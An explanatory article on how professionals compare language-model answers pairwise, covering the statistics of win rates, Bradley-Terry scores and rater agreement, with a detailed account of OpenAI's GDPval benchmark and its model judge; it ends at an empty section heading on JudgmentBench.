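# How human experts compare language model answers, and how far their judgements can be relied on

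## How an expert comparison works and how its results are read

Expert comparison is a way of evaluating language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People with professional training read two answers to the same task and say which is better. The method suits work that has no answer key. Software can check a sum or a multiple-choice answer, but two competent lawyers may write different letters to the same client, and it takes a lawyer to judge whether either is good. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and AI companies ran such comparisons in law, medicine, education, scientific research and office work. They use the results to rank models, and developers use judgements of the same kind to train models.

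An expert rater is someone who judges answers in a field where they hold a qualification or have worked professionally, and a lay rater is someone without that training. A study's panel is the group of raters who take part in it, and a pairwise comparison is one rater's verdict on two answers. Psychologists worked out the theory of pairwise comparison in the 1920s, using things like handwriting samples, and English exam boards have used the method since the 1990s to check whether their standards match. Much of what is known about its weaknesses comes from comparisons of school essays.

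### One task, two answers

In an invented example, a company rents an office on a ten-year lease. It may leave after five years if it gives six months' written notice and has paid all the rent due by the leaving date. The company asks its lawyer what it has to do to leave, and by when, and two models each draft a reply. Answer A is short and gives the right deadline for the notice, but leaves out the condition about the rent. Answer B is twice as long and explains both conditions, but puts the deadline a month too late. The company could lose its right to leave through either mistake.

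For *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers in two ways. Eleven worked at two large US firms and volunteered through the firms' pro bono programmes. The other forty came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for AI development. The recruitment route probably affects which lawyers take part, since a volunteer at a large firm and a lawyer who takes on annotation work may have quite different practices.

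Someone then has to check that the raters have the credentials they claim. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians put their own questions to two models at once. American clinicians log in through Doximity, a professional network that links accounts to licensed clinicians, or enter their National Provider Identifier, which the site verifies at sign-up. Clinicians elsewhere have to supply a national ID, an institutional email address or something similar, but nobody verifies it because credentials vary too much between countries.

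The instructions specify who the letter is for, what raters should weigh and how long they should take. Yang and colleagues encouraged their lawyers to spend no more than twenty minutes on an evaluation and let them skip tasks outside their expertise. Skipping keeps out uninformed votes, but it also lets raters partly choose which tasks they judge, so easy and familiar tasks may collect more votes.

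The next step is blinding, which means hiding from the rater who or what produced each answer. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written survey articles, experts saw "Response A" and "Response B" side by side, without model names or identifying metadata. Raters can still see length, tone and layout, so a lawyer who uses one of the models every day may well recognise its style.

The software should also randomise, for each rater, which answer appears on the left. Suppose a tired lawyer picks the left-hand answer whenever the two look equally good. If Answer A is always on the left, it gets all those votes. If the order is random, the votes divide about evenly, and the habit adds noise instead of bias. Order probably matters more with long documents. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) reports a concern raised by the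 assessment researcher Tom Bramley that a judge can take in two short items together but has to remember the first long one while reading the second.

The options given to raters also affect the results. Yang and colleagues required their lawyers to choose one of the two answers. *SurveyLens* also let experts choose a tie, and clinicians on MedArena could choose the first model, the second, a tie, or neither. A forced choice reveals slight preferences that raters might otherwise report as ties, but it also records some arbitrary choices as preferences. Only the "neither" option lets raters show that both answers are unacceptable. A lawyer may think Answer B is the better letter but still refuse to send it. Without a "neither" option, her vote looks like any other vote for B, so a model could win every comparison and still be unfit for use.

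Many studies also ask experts to explain their choices. On MedArena this is optional, and clinicians gave a reason for 153 of 1,571 votes, so the reasons come only from those who chose to write one. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) invited judges of school geography essays to type at most a sentence, because they thought that writing considered comments would disrupt the overall impression they wanted judges to form.

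### Three ways to use criteria

A criterion is a stated quality on which raters judge answers, such as accuracy or completeness. In papers, "expert judgements against criteria" can refer to three quite different procedures.

In the loosest procedure, the rater makes one overall choice, using the criteria as guidance. Whitehouse and Pollitt gave their judges two official statements of what matters in geography, then asked which essay showed more evidence of a higher level of development in those things. The judges decided how to weigh one quality against another. In the second procedure, the rater makes a separate choice on each criterion. Each comparison in *SurveyLens* contributes to three ratings, one each for outline, content and references, so a system can lead on one and trail on another. In the third, the rater doesn't compare answers but scores each one alone against a rubric, which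 is a list of criteria, usually with points. Each rubric that Yang and colleagues used was specific to one legal task, with points added for structure, style and substance and deducted for invented or irrelevant material.

A lawyer can reach different verdicts under the three procedures without changing her opinions. Suppose the rubric for the lease letter gives four points for the right deadline, four for the rent condition and two for plain language. Answer A scores 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 and Answer B scores 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, so A wins. On separate criteria, the lawyer picks A for accuracy, B for completeness and A for clarity. Asked for one overall choice, she picks B, because a colleague will quickly check the deadline but will not notice that the rent condition is missing. Her verdicts are consistent, because the rubric fixed the weights before she saw the letters, while the overall choice let her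 set them herself.

An overall choice can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list, but it leaves little record of what they were. A rubric leaves a record that others can audit, but only of the qualities its writer foresaw. Asking raters to make a separate choice on each criterion looks like a good compromise, but they may not keep those choices separate. Assessment researchers use the term "halo effect" for cases where an overall impression influences the judgement on each criterion. Yang and colleagues had the same pool of lawyers both compare and score answers, which makes it possible to measure how the two methods differ.

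### From handwriting to school essays

The theory goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone started from what looks like a nuisance: a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always choose the same one. He used the inconsistency as his measuring instrument. Each sample makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. The closer the typical values of two samples lie, the more often the weaker one wins, so the share of votes gives the distance between them. In the simplest of his five versions, which assumes that all impressions vary by the same amount and independently of each other, the rule is:

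distance = 1.414 × z

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve that has the winning sample's share of judgements below it. If 60% of judgements favour one sample, z is 0.25 and the distance is 0.36. If 80% do, z is 0.84 and the distance is 1.19. Distance is measured in standard deviations of a single impression.

Thurstone designed the law for one observer who judges each pair many times and is not allowed to answer "equal". To extend it to a group, he had to assume that different people's impressions vary in the same way as one person's repeated impressions. He thought this assumption was safe for judgements of handwriting if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. A panel of lawyers is split in this way if half care most about dates and half about missing conditions.

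Alastair Pollitt, an English assessment researcher, brought the method into schools as a replacement for marking, under the name comparative judgement. Whitehouse and Pollitt make a strong argument for it: comparison cancels out differences in examiners' severity, as long as the judges share an idea of what good work looks like. If a strict examiner would give two essays 5 and 6, and a lenient one would give them 8 and 9, they still agree that the second essay is better.

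The other argument, that people are better at comparing than at scoring, has less support than its popularity suggests. Kelly and colleagues found that its advocates rarely cite anyone except Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming. Laming wrote that all judgements are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal". Yang and colleagues also credit Thurstone with observing that people compare better than they score, but his 1927 paper shows how to build a scale from comparisons and does not test them against scoring.

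In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher used 150 English essays that 17 examiners had each marked in the ordinary way, and that other examiners had compared in pairs in a separate study. They replaced each real verdict with one based on the marks. For example, if a given marker had scored essay 108 above essay 20, essay 108 won the comparison. These artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as the real ones did. On this evidence, the benefit came from using a statistical model to pool about 13 judgements on each essay, and the act of comparing added little.

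Comparing essays was quicker than marking them, though. A comparison took 3.5 minutes on average, while examiners recalled taking roughly 7 minutes to mark one essay. Since each comparison covers two essays, Benton and Gallacher estimated that comparing was about four times as fast per essay. The time saved is a real advantage in a study of language models when the raters are lawyers or doctors, but it is no reason to trust one expert's vote on one pair.

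School researchers judge whether there are enough votes by the reliability of the scores, the extent to which differences in scores reflect real differences and not error, on a scale from 0 to 1. The transparent way to estimate reliability is to split the panel at random into halves, compute scores from each half and correlate them. A common shortcut, scale separation reliability, subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the scores and divides the result by that variance. With a variance of 4 and an average squared standard error of 0.8, reliability is (4 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.8.

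Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, pooled 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 datasets, some from outside education. They concluded that ten comparisons for every item are generally enough, but advised researchers to aim for 0.8 on the shortcut measure rather than the customary 0.7. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), which used simulated votes where the true scores are known, recommends 41 comparisons per item.

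None of these figures carries over directly to language models, because most model studies score a model, whose answers vary from task to task, rather than a fixed text such as a school essay. A hundred votes on the lease letter would establish which letter lawyers prefer, but would give almost no evidence of which model writes better letters.

### Turning votes into scores

Suppose a third model, C, joins the first two, and two lawyers each judge the same twenty tasks with a forced choice. They compare Model A with Model B on ten tasks and B with C on the other ten, but never A with C. The invented votes are as follows.

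| | A against B | B against C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both lawyers choose the first-named model | 5 tasks | 7 tasks |
| Both choose the second-named model | 3 tasks | 1 task |
| The lawyers split, once each way | 2 tasks | 2 tasks |
| Total votes | 12 to 8 | 16 to 4 |

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

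Model A scores 12/20, or 60%. Model B scores (8 + 16)/40, also 60%. Model C scores 4/20, or 20%.

Counting a tie as half a win is a convention that not everyone follows. Suppose the lawyers had had a tie button, and the twenty votes between A and B had been ten for A, six for B and four ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is still 60%. Dropping the ties gives 10 / 16 = 62.5%, counting only outright wins gives 50%, and reporting "wins or ties" gives 70%. Readers should know which method a paper uses before comparing its percentage with another paper's.

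Models A and B look equal on win rate, but B earned two thirds of its wins against the weak Model C. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for the strength of the opposition. It gives each competitor one strength score, and the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

In this formula a and b are the strengths of the two models and e is about 2.718. It is close kin to Thurstone's law, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. An equivalent way to write it is that a − b equals the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. A computer looks for the set of strengths that makes the observed votes most probable. Here a pocket calculator will do:

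- a − b = ln(12 / 8) = 0.41
- b − c = ln(16 / 4) = 1.39

Only the differences between scores matter, so we can set B's score to zero, which puts A at 0.41 and C at −1.39. Model A therefore ranks above B after all. We can also use the formula to predict how A would do against C, although the two were never compared. Their scores differ by 1.79, so A should beat C in about 86% of comparisons.

That forecast depends on the assumption that one number is enough to describe each model. If C were good at exactly the things A does badly, the forecast would be wrong, and we couldn't tell from these forty votes. The statistical model also fails when one side wins every vote, because twenty wins to none imply an infinite gap between the two scores. Software usually adds a constraint to prevent this.

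Some leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo adjusts the two scores after each vote, so the order of the votes affects the result, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once. Neither method is always necessary. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies and found that raw scores gave less reliable or less valid results than the fitted model in only about a fifth of cases. Fitting is most useful when some language models have had easier opponents than others.

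A score also needs a margin of error. A fair coin gives twelve or more heads in twenty tosses about a quarter of the time, so a score of 12 to 8 is weak evidence that A is better than B. Sixteen or more heads come up in only about one in 170 sets of twenty tosses, so 16 to 4 is much stronger evidence. The coin comparison still overstates the evidence, because two lawyers who read the same ten pairs do not supply twenty independent votes. Yang and colleagues deal with problems of this kind by bootstrapping. They redraw their data at random 2,000 times, recompute the result each time and see how much it varies.

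### What an agreement rate is worth

The agreement rate is how often two raters give the same verdict on the same comparison:

agreement rate = comparisons with the same verdict / all comparisons

The two lawyers agree on eight of the ten tasks comparing A and B (5 + 3) and on eight of the ten comparing B and C (7 + 1), a rate of 80% for each pair.

They are not equally impressive. Both lawyers chose B over C in eight tasks out of ten. Two people who each picked B eight times in ten without reading a word would both say "B" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of tasks and both say "C" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and so agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

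kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For B against C, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38. For A against B, each lawyer split six to four, so chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 and kappa is 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The same 80% agreement can therefore give very different kappas, depending on how lopsided the verdicts are.

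| How each rater's verdicts divide | Chance agreement | Observed agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 80% | 0.58 |
| 80 to 20 | 68% | 80% | 0.38 |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 80% | −0.11 |

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of sixteen judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to Cohen's kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.43, which is the value 71.4% agreement gives when chance agreement is 50%. A common rule of thumb counts this as "moderate". Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35). Some papers report Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also handles missing votes.

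Kappa can also mislead. If Model C is much worse than Model B, two careful lawyers will both choose B nearly every time, and the formula will count most of their agreement as chance. A low kappa with a high agreement rate may therefore mean that the raters were careless or that one model was clearly better, and only the full table of votes can help to tell which. A paper should report the agreement rate, kappa and the split of verdicts together.

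An agreement figure also depends on whom each rater is compared with. Yang and colleagues report that a lawyer's verdict matched the majority verdict of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, which is a different measure from agreement between two individuals. Because the lawyers generally saw different versions of the answers, the figure measures agreement about levels of quality rather than about identical texts.

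### Agreement and validity

A comparison is reliable if raters would give the same result again, and valid if that result reflects what matters. Suppose all the lawyers on the panel skim the two lease letters and choose B because it is longer and looks more thorough. They agree perfectly, but the client still misses the deadline. Yang and colleagues point out that in expert evaluation in general, raters can converge on surface features that are only loosely related to quality.

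Kelly and colleagues describe a study in which pupils and teachers separately compared the same reports of a chemistry experiment. The pupils favoured factual recall and the teachers favoured scientific explanation, but both groups produced highly reliable scales (0.89 and 0.87). The reliability figures do not show which group was right about chemistry.

A reliability figure can rise without any improvement in the judging. In adaptive comparative judgement, software keeps pairing essays whose scores are close, to avoid wasting votes on obvious contests. Whitehouse and Pollitt used it to rank 564 essays with 23 judges and reported a reliability of 0.97. In the data that Benton and Gallacher examined, adaptive pairing also reached 0.97, while random pairing of the same essays reached 0.72. Yet the scores from random pairing better predicted how pupils did elsewhere, which showed that the adaptive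 method had inflated the coefficient.

Benton and Gallacher could find this out because they had other exam results to check against. Professional work seldom has such a check. Yang and colleagues point out that case outcomes are a poor measure of a legal brief's quality, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law is on its side. They instead had a model deliberately write better and worse versions and tested whether lawyers could tell them apart. This gives a known order to compare the lawyers' judgements with, although someone has to decide what "better" means when making the versions.

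Low agreement can also reflect reasonable differences in what experts consider most important. Two good lawyers may differ over the lease letters because one worries more about the wrong date and the other about the missing condition, both of which matter to the client. Pooling their votes into a near-tie hides this disagreement, which users of the models might want to know about.

### What years of experience record

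Papers usually justify calling their raters experts by giving the raters' self-reported years of professional practice. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* reported between 3 and 35 years, with a median of 10. On MedArena, 62% of clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience and 19% had more than twenty.

Such figures record elapsed time, but not whether the years were full-time or how many were spent on the kind of work being compared. The usual checks confirm narrower facts. For example, a valid provider number shows that its holder is a licensed American healthcare provider. This is a good safeguard against impostors, but it doesn't show how well the holder would judge an answer about stroke imaging. A law firm that lends its own staff presumably knows more about their careers than a website can show.

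Seniority differs from years of experience because it depends on promotion. Among the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, 37.3% were senior associates, 11.8% were partners and 9.8% held counsel positions, while 62.7% reported eight or more years of practice. Specialty is separate from both. A partner with 25 years in criminal defence has more experience and a higher rank than a third-year associate who handles office leases all day, but the associate is more likely to notice that the notice deadline is wrong by a month. Yang and colleagues recorded practice areas and let lawyers choose more than one; 70.6% named litigation and 62.7% transactions. The MedArena clinicians came from 106 subspecialties, but they ask their own questions, so they have at least some reason to care about the answers.

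Skill at judging is the hardest of the four to establish, and it affects the votes most directly. Kelly and colleagues complain that writers on comparative judgement seldom define "expert", and that in practice the word can mean knowledge of the subject, skill in assessment or experience of teaching at the right level. They also point out that one of Pollitt's proposals is circular. It would let almost anyone judge and then exclude the "misfits" whose verdicts differ from the rest, which defines an expert as someone who agrees with the panel.

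Exam boards test judging skill more directly. AQA, an English board, grades its examiners from A to E after each exam series, partly on the quality of their marking, and the examiners whom Whitehouse and Pollitt recruited all held an A, B or C. Finding out whether judges with longer practice judge better requires data of this sort. A study of language models could collect some by mixing in a few pairs with a known right answer, such as two copies of the lease letter that differ only in the deadline, and counting how often each lawyer picks the right one.

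## GDPval, where professionals compare model work with human work

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test of how well AI models do office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people compare a model's work with that of a human professional in their own occupation and say which was better. The results therefore show how models compare with people as well as with each other.

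### The assignments

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP). The team took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and from each chose up to five mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay. An occupation counted as mainly digital if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classed at least 60% of its duties as digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants, film editors, concierges and private detectives. People in those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI publicly released 220 of them, five per occupation, and the published results come from that set.

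Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work that a professional made in response. In one example, from a conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a document of instructions and another of screenshots into a branded PDF manual for booking the club's guest accommodation. The released tasks take a person 404 minutes (nearly seven hours) on average, according to estimates that the task writers made and other professionals checked.

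Each task, including the human deliverable, went through at least three human reviews, and its writer revised it along the way, so the human work in GDPval is probably more polished than most professional work. Each task also has only one human deliverable, so the model is compared with one person's work, and another competent professional might have done better or worse.

The requests are unusually clear, too. Professionals rated 89% of the released tasks as well specified. In a side experiment on an earlier version of the set, the team cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests. GDPval scores therefore apply to work that somebody has already defined carefully, and in many jobs defining the work is a large part of the effort.

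### Who the graders were

The professionals OpenAI recruited to write GDPval's tasks had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI then brought in additional experts to do the grading. People often cite the experience figures as if they described GDPval's experts in general, but the paper gives them for the task writers.

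Patwardhan and colleagues give more detail about these graders in the 2026 conference version of the paper. The graders also needed at least four years' full-time work in the occupation. OpenAI screened applicants on their CVs and in an AI-assisted interview, and graders had to complete a questionnaire specific to their occupation, which checked something other than years of experience. About one applicant in ten got through. Most of the experts lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and OpenAI paid at least $40 an hour. The paper gives no separate average for the graders' experience, so the 14-year average can't be assumed to apply to them.

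Graders received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables, with ties allowed, and had to justify their choices in writing. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

The nine votes on each task are not independent tests, because they all compare the model's work with the same human deliverable. Each model receives 45 votes per occupation, but these cover only five tasks, so a claim that a model has caught up with lawyers, for example, would rest on five pieces of legal work.

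Patwardhan and colleagues also note that "items were not randomized", which probably refers to the order in which graders saw the tasks. If the two deliverables also had fixed positions on the screen, a habit of favouring one side could have affected the results.

### What the graders preferred

The team tested seven models, all now well behind the best available. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with graders judging 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the human's or better. The first version of the paper called this "just over half", which the 2026 version corrects to "just under half". The figure counts each tie as a full success. OpenAI's public leaderboard reports one figure with ties and another without, as noted by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

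OpenAI's own models had improved quickly. The paper lists win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

To find out why graders rejected model work, the team used a model to sort their written justifications into types of failure. The table shows each type as a share of all samples.

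| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Requested deliverable missing | 1.8% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Required content missing | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Required visuals missing | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Wrong format | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Unusable files | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
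| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that models lost mostly because they did not follow instructions, and that factual errors were fairly rare. Factual errors may have been more common than this suggests, because the labels come from what graders wrote and leave out any error that no grader noticed. For example, if a lawyer grading the lease letter did not notice that its deadline was wrong, the data would not include that error.

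The gaps between models also partly reflect the software around them. The team ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through the companies' own apps, and reports that Gemini and Grok could produce only plain text documents in these tests. Claude and GPT-5 could make PDFs and other files. When a grader rejected Grok's work because the spreadsheet was missing, the judgement was fair to the client but was little evidence of how well Grok understood accounting.

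The table leaves out most of the losses. Claude's column adds up to less than 15%, yet Claude lost more than half of its comparisons. Some justifications were too unclear to label. In many other cases, presumably, the model had made no particular mistake and the human's work was better.

A second round of grading supports this. The team took a subset of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version and asked other experts in the same occupations how bad they were, which a win rate doesn't show because it counts all losses equally. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. "Bad" and "catastrophic" ratings together made up about 29%. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better after all. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used the work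 although the human's was stronger.

The team re-rated only GPT-5's losses, so the 23% does not show whether its overall score is too low. Suppose GPT-5 wins 39 comparisons in 100 and loses 61, with no ties. Reversing 23% of the losses would give it about 14 more wins. But if the second group of experts judges in the same way as the first, a loss in the first rating and a win in the second should be as common as the reverse. The second group would then also reverse about 14 of the 39 wins, or 36%, and the score would stay the same. The re-rating does measure how much a single verdict depends on who gives it.

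### How style can break the blinding

OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change their style or content, and Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders may still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, apparently because it used characters that the files could not display.

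Each pair in GDPval contains one human deliverable and one made by a model, so a grader can favour one side just by noticing which looks machine-made, without knowing which model made it. This could affect the votes in either direction. An accountant who dislikes automation might mark the model's work down, while one who expects little of it might be generous. The team could have asked graders, after each vote, which deliverable they thought was human, and compared the verdicts of those who guessed correctly with those of the rest. That comparison still wouldn't show whether recognising the model's work changed the votes, because poor model work is probably also easier to spot.

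Appearance can also legitimately affect a verdict, since clients care whether a slide is readable. The team wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting its work. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate with human graders rose by five percentage points. The prompt also asked for correct and concise work, so better appearance may not explain the whole gain.

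### How far the graders agreed

To measure agreement, the team turned each verdict into a score: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂ on the same sample:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between graders in GDPval averaged 70.8%. Two graders score 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if only one of them chose a tie, and 0 if their verdicts are opposite. GDPval averages these scores over every pair of graders who judged the same sample, and then over the samples.

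Three graders form three pairs. If all three agree, agreement on that sample is 100%. If two prefer the model's work and one prefers the human's, only one pair agrees, so agreement is 33%. If nobody had ever chosen a tie, an average of 70.8% would mean that the graders were unanimous on about 56% of samples and split two to one on the other 44%.

Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Suppose two graders vote without reading anything, and each chooses the model 40% of the time, a tie 10% of the time and the human 50% of the time.

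- They give the same verdict in 0.40² + 0.10² + 0.50² = 42% of cases, for full credit.
- One chooses a tie and the other doesn't in 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of cases, for half credit, which adds 9 points.
- They give opposite verdicts in the remaining 40%, for no credit.

They would agree 42 + 9 = 51% of the time. The real graders therefore did about 20 percentage points better than chance, out of a possible 49, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.40.

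Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, because they considered such statistics less suitable for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. However, linearly weighted kappa, a standard version for ordered verdicts, gives the same half credit for a tie and would have made the figures easier to compare with those of other studies.

### What a comparison costs

A comparison took over an hour on average. An expert judging a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, which GDPval valued at $86, using the median wage for each occupation. GDPval reports that GPT-5 produced a deliverable for about 76 cents, so judging one cost more than a hundred times as much as making it. At these wages, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost between $94,000, if each took an hour, and $170,000, if each took 109 minutes. The market price is probably higher, since OpenAI recruited people with more experience than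 the median worker.

The team used the same figures to estimate how much time a model saves. In the simplest scenario, a professional asks the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the model's work is not better than a human's:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

For GPT-5, the expected time is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, against 404 without the model. GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as a person, but a professional using it finishes only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. With GPT-4o, which won far less often, the professional would take longer than without it.

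These estimates are rough. They understate the benefit of using a model by treating every losing deliverable as useless, although experts found about half of GPT-5's losses acceptable. But they also assume that the reviewer can tell whether the model's work is good enough, which overstates the benefit, because someone using a model at work lacks the finished human version that GDPval's graders had for comparison. The estimates also leave out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

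### The model judge

Because expert grading is expensive, OpenAI also built a model judge based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a rubric that experts wrote and checked, and it picks the better deliverable. The judge has no internet access, runs only Python code and processes sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading because of limitations like these.

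By the same agreement formula, the model judge matched human graders 65.7% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as within 5% of the agreement between humans. If chance alone gives 51%, the judge's agreement with a human is 14.7 points above chance, and a second expert's is 19.8 points above. The judge therefore achieves about three quarters of the agreement beyond chance that another expert would, with a kappa of 0.30 compared with 0.40 for the humans. The 51% is only an illustration, since the judge may divide its verdicts differently from the graders, but a judge that chose each side half the time and never declared a tie would still score 50% by chance.

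A judge could agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. Two experts often disagree because each is a little erratic, and a very good judge would be less so. When there are no ties, a judge that always sided with the majority of the three graders would match a randomly chosen one of them about 85% of the time, well above the model judge's rate.

Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that bad work is easier to tell apart from the human's. Agreement by chance is also higher for these models. If graders prefer the model 10% of the time, tie 5% and prefer the human 85%, voting at random in those proportions would produce 78% agreement. A model judge can look reliable on weak models just by nearly always choosing the human's work.

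The judge agreed less with experts when it graded OpenAI's strong models. Strong models are harder to judge in general, and human graders also agreed less about them. But difficulty alone does not explain why the gap between the judge and the humans was smaller for other companies' models. The judge runs on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models often favour their own responses.

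An outside test produced a result consistent with favouritism. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, part of a public collection of AI tests hosted by the UK government, describes a run of GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. The testers sent the deliverables to OpenAI's model judge, which gave them an average score of 47.3%, with a margin of 6.2 points either way. OpenAI's leaderboard lists the same model and setting at 31.9% for wins alone and 34.6% with ties. The difference is too big to be sampling error on the judge's side, but it doesn't prove favouritism, because the testers gave GPT-5 somewhat different tools and so the judge graded different deliverables. Settling the question would require giving the same deliverables to experts and to the judge, and checking whether the judge chose GPT-5 more often than the experts did.

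### Scores since 2025

Several later results were published under the GDPval name, but professionals may not have graded them. The 2026 conference poster reports that several newer models had passed 50% and that the best one won or tied about 74% of the time. It describes both expert grading and the model judge as parts of GDPval but does not specify which produced the new figures.

The most up-to-date leaderboard, run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, uses models as judges. GDPval-AA takes OpenAI's 220 tasks but compares models with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings. The first version had a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *GDPval-AA v2*, from systems-analysis.ru, reports that in June 2026 the company replaced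 that judge with a rotating panel of three models and set the scale so that human work stood at roughly 1,000. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, mentions "blind pairwise comparisons", which a reader could easily take to mean human ones, but the company's methodology page attributes the scoring to a "judge panel".

| Result | Opponent | Who graded |
| --- | --- | --- |
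| Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% wins or ties (2025) | Human work | Experts |
| GPT-5 at low reasoning, 47.3% average score (Inspect Evals) | Human work | OpenAI's model judge |
| Best model on the conference poster, about 74% wins or ties (2026) | Human work | Not stated |
| GPT-5.2, Elo 1,428 (first GDPval-AA) | Other models | One model |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Elo 1,866 (GDPval-AA v2.1, late 2026) | Other models | Panel of models |

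The two Elo scores come from different scales, so the table does not show a rise of 438 points. Version 2.1 sets its scale by fixing the score of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. The top three models are too close to separate. Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. A ten-point lead means an expected win rate of just over 51%. Using a panel should reduce the effect of any one model's bias towards its own family, but it cannot remove a bias that all three judges share, such as one towards long or glossy documents.

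OpenAI has become less consistent about reporting GDPval scores. It published none for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. But it still uses the benchmark in its economic research. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar looked at whether business departments adopted the company's most capable models faster when those models had improved more on GDPval tasks.

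This kind of check is useful because it compares the benchmark with what people do at work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between GPT-5.6's gains and growth in use across 19 departments. A correlation of that size accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only 19 of them the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. The article does not mention whether experts or a model graded GPT-5.6.

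## JudgmentBench, where lawyers both compared answers and scored them

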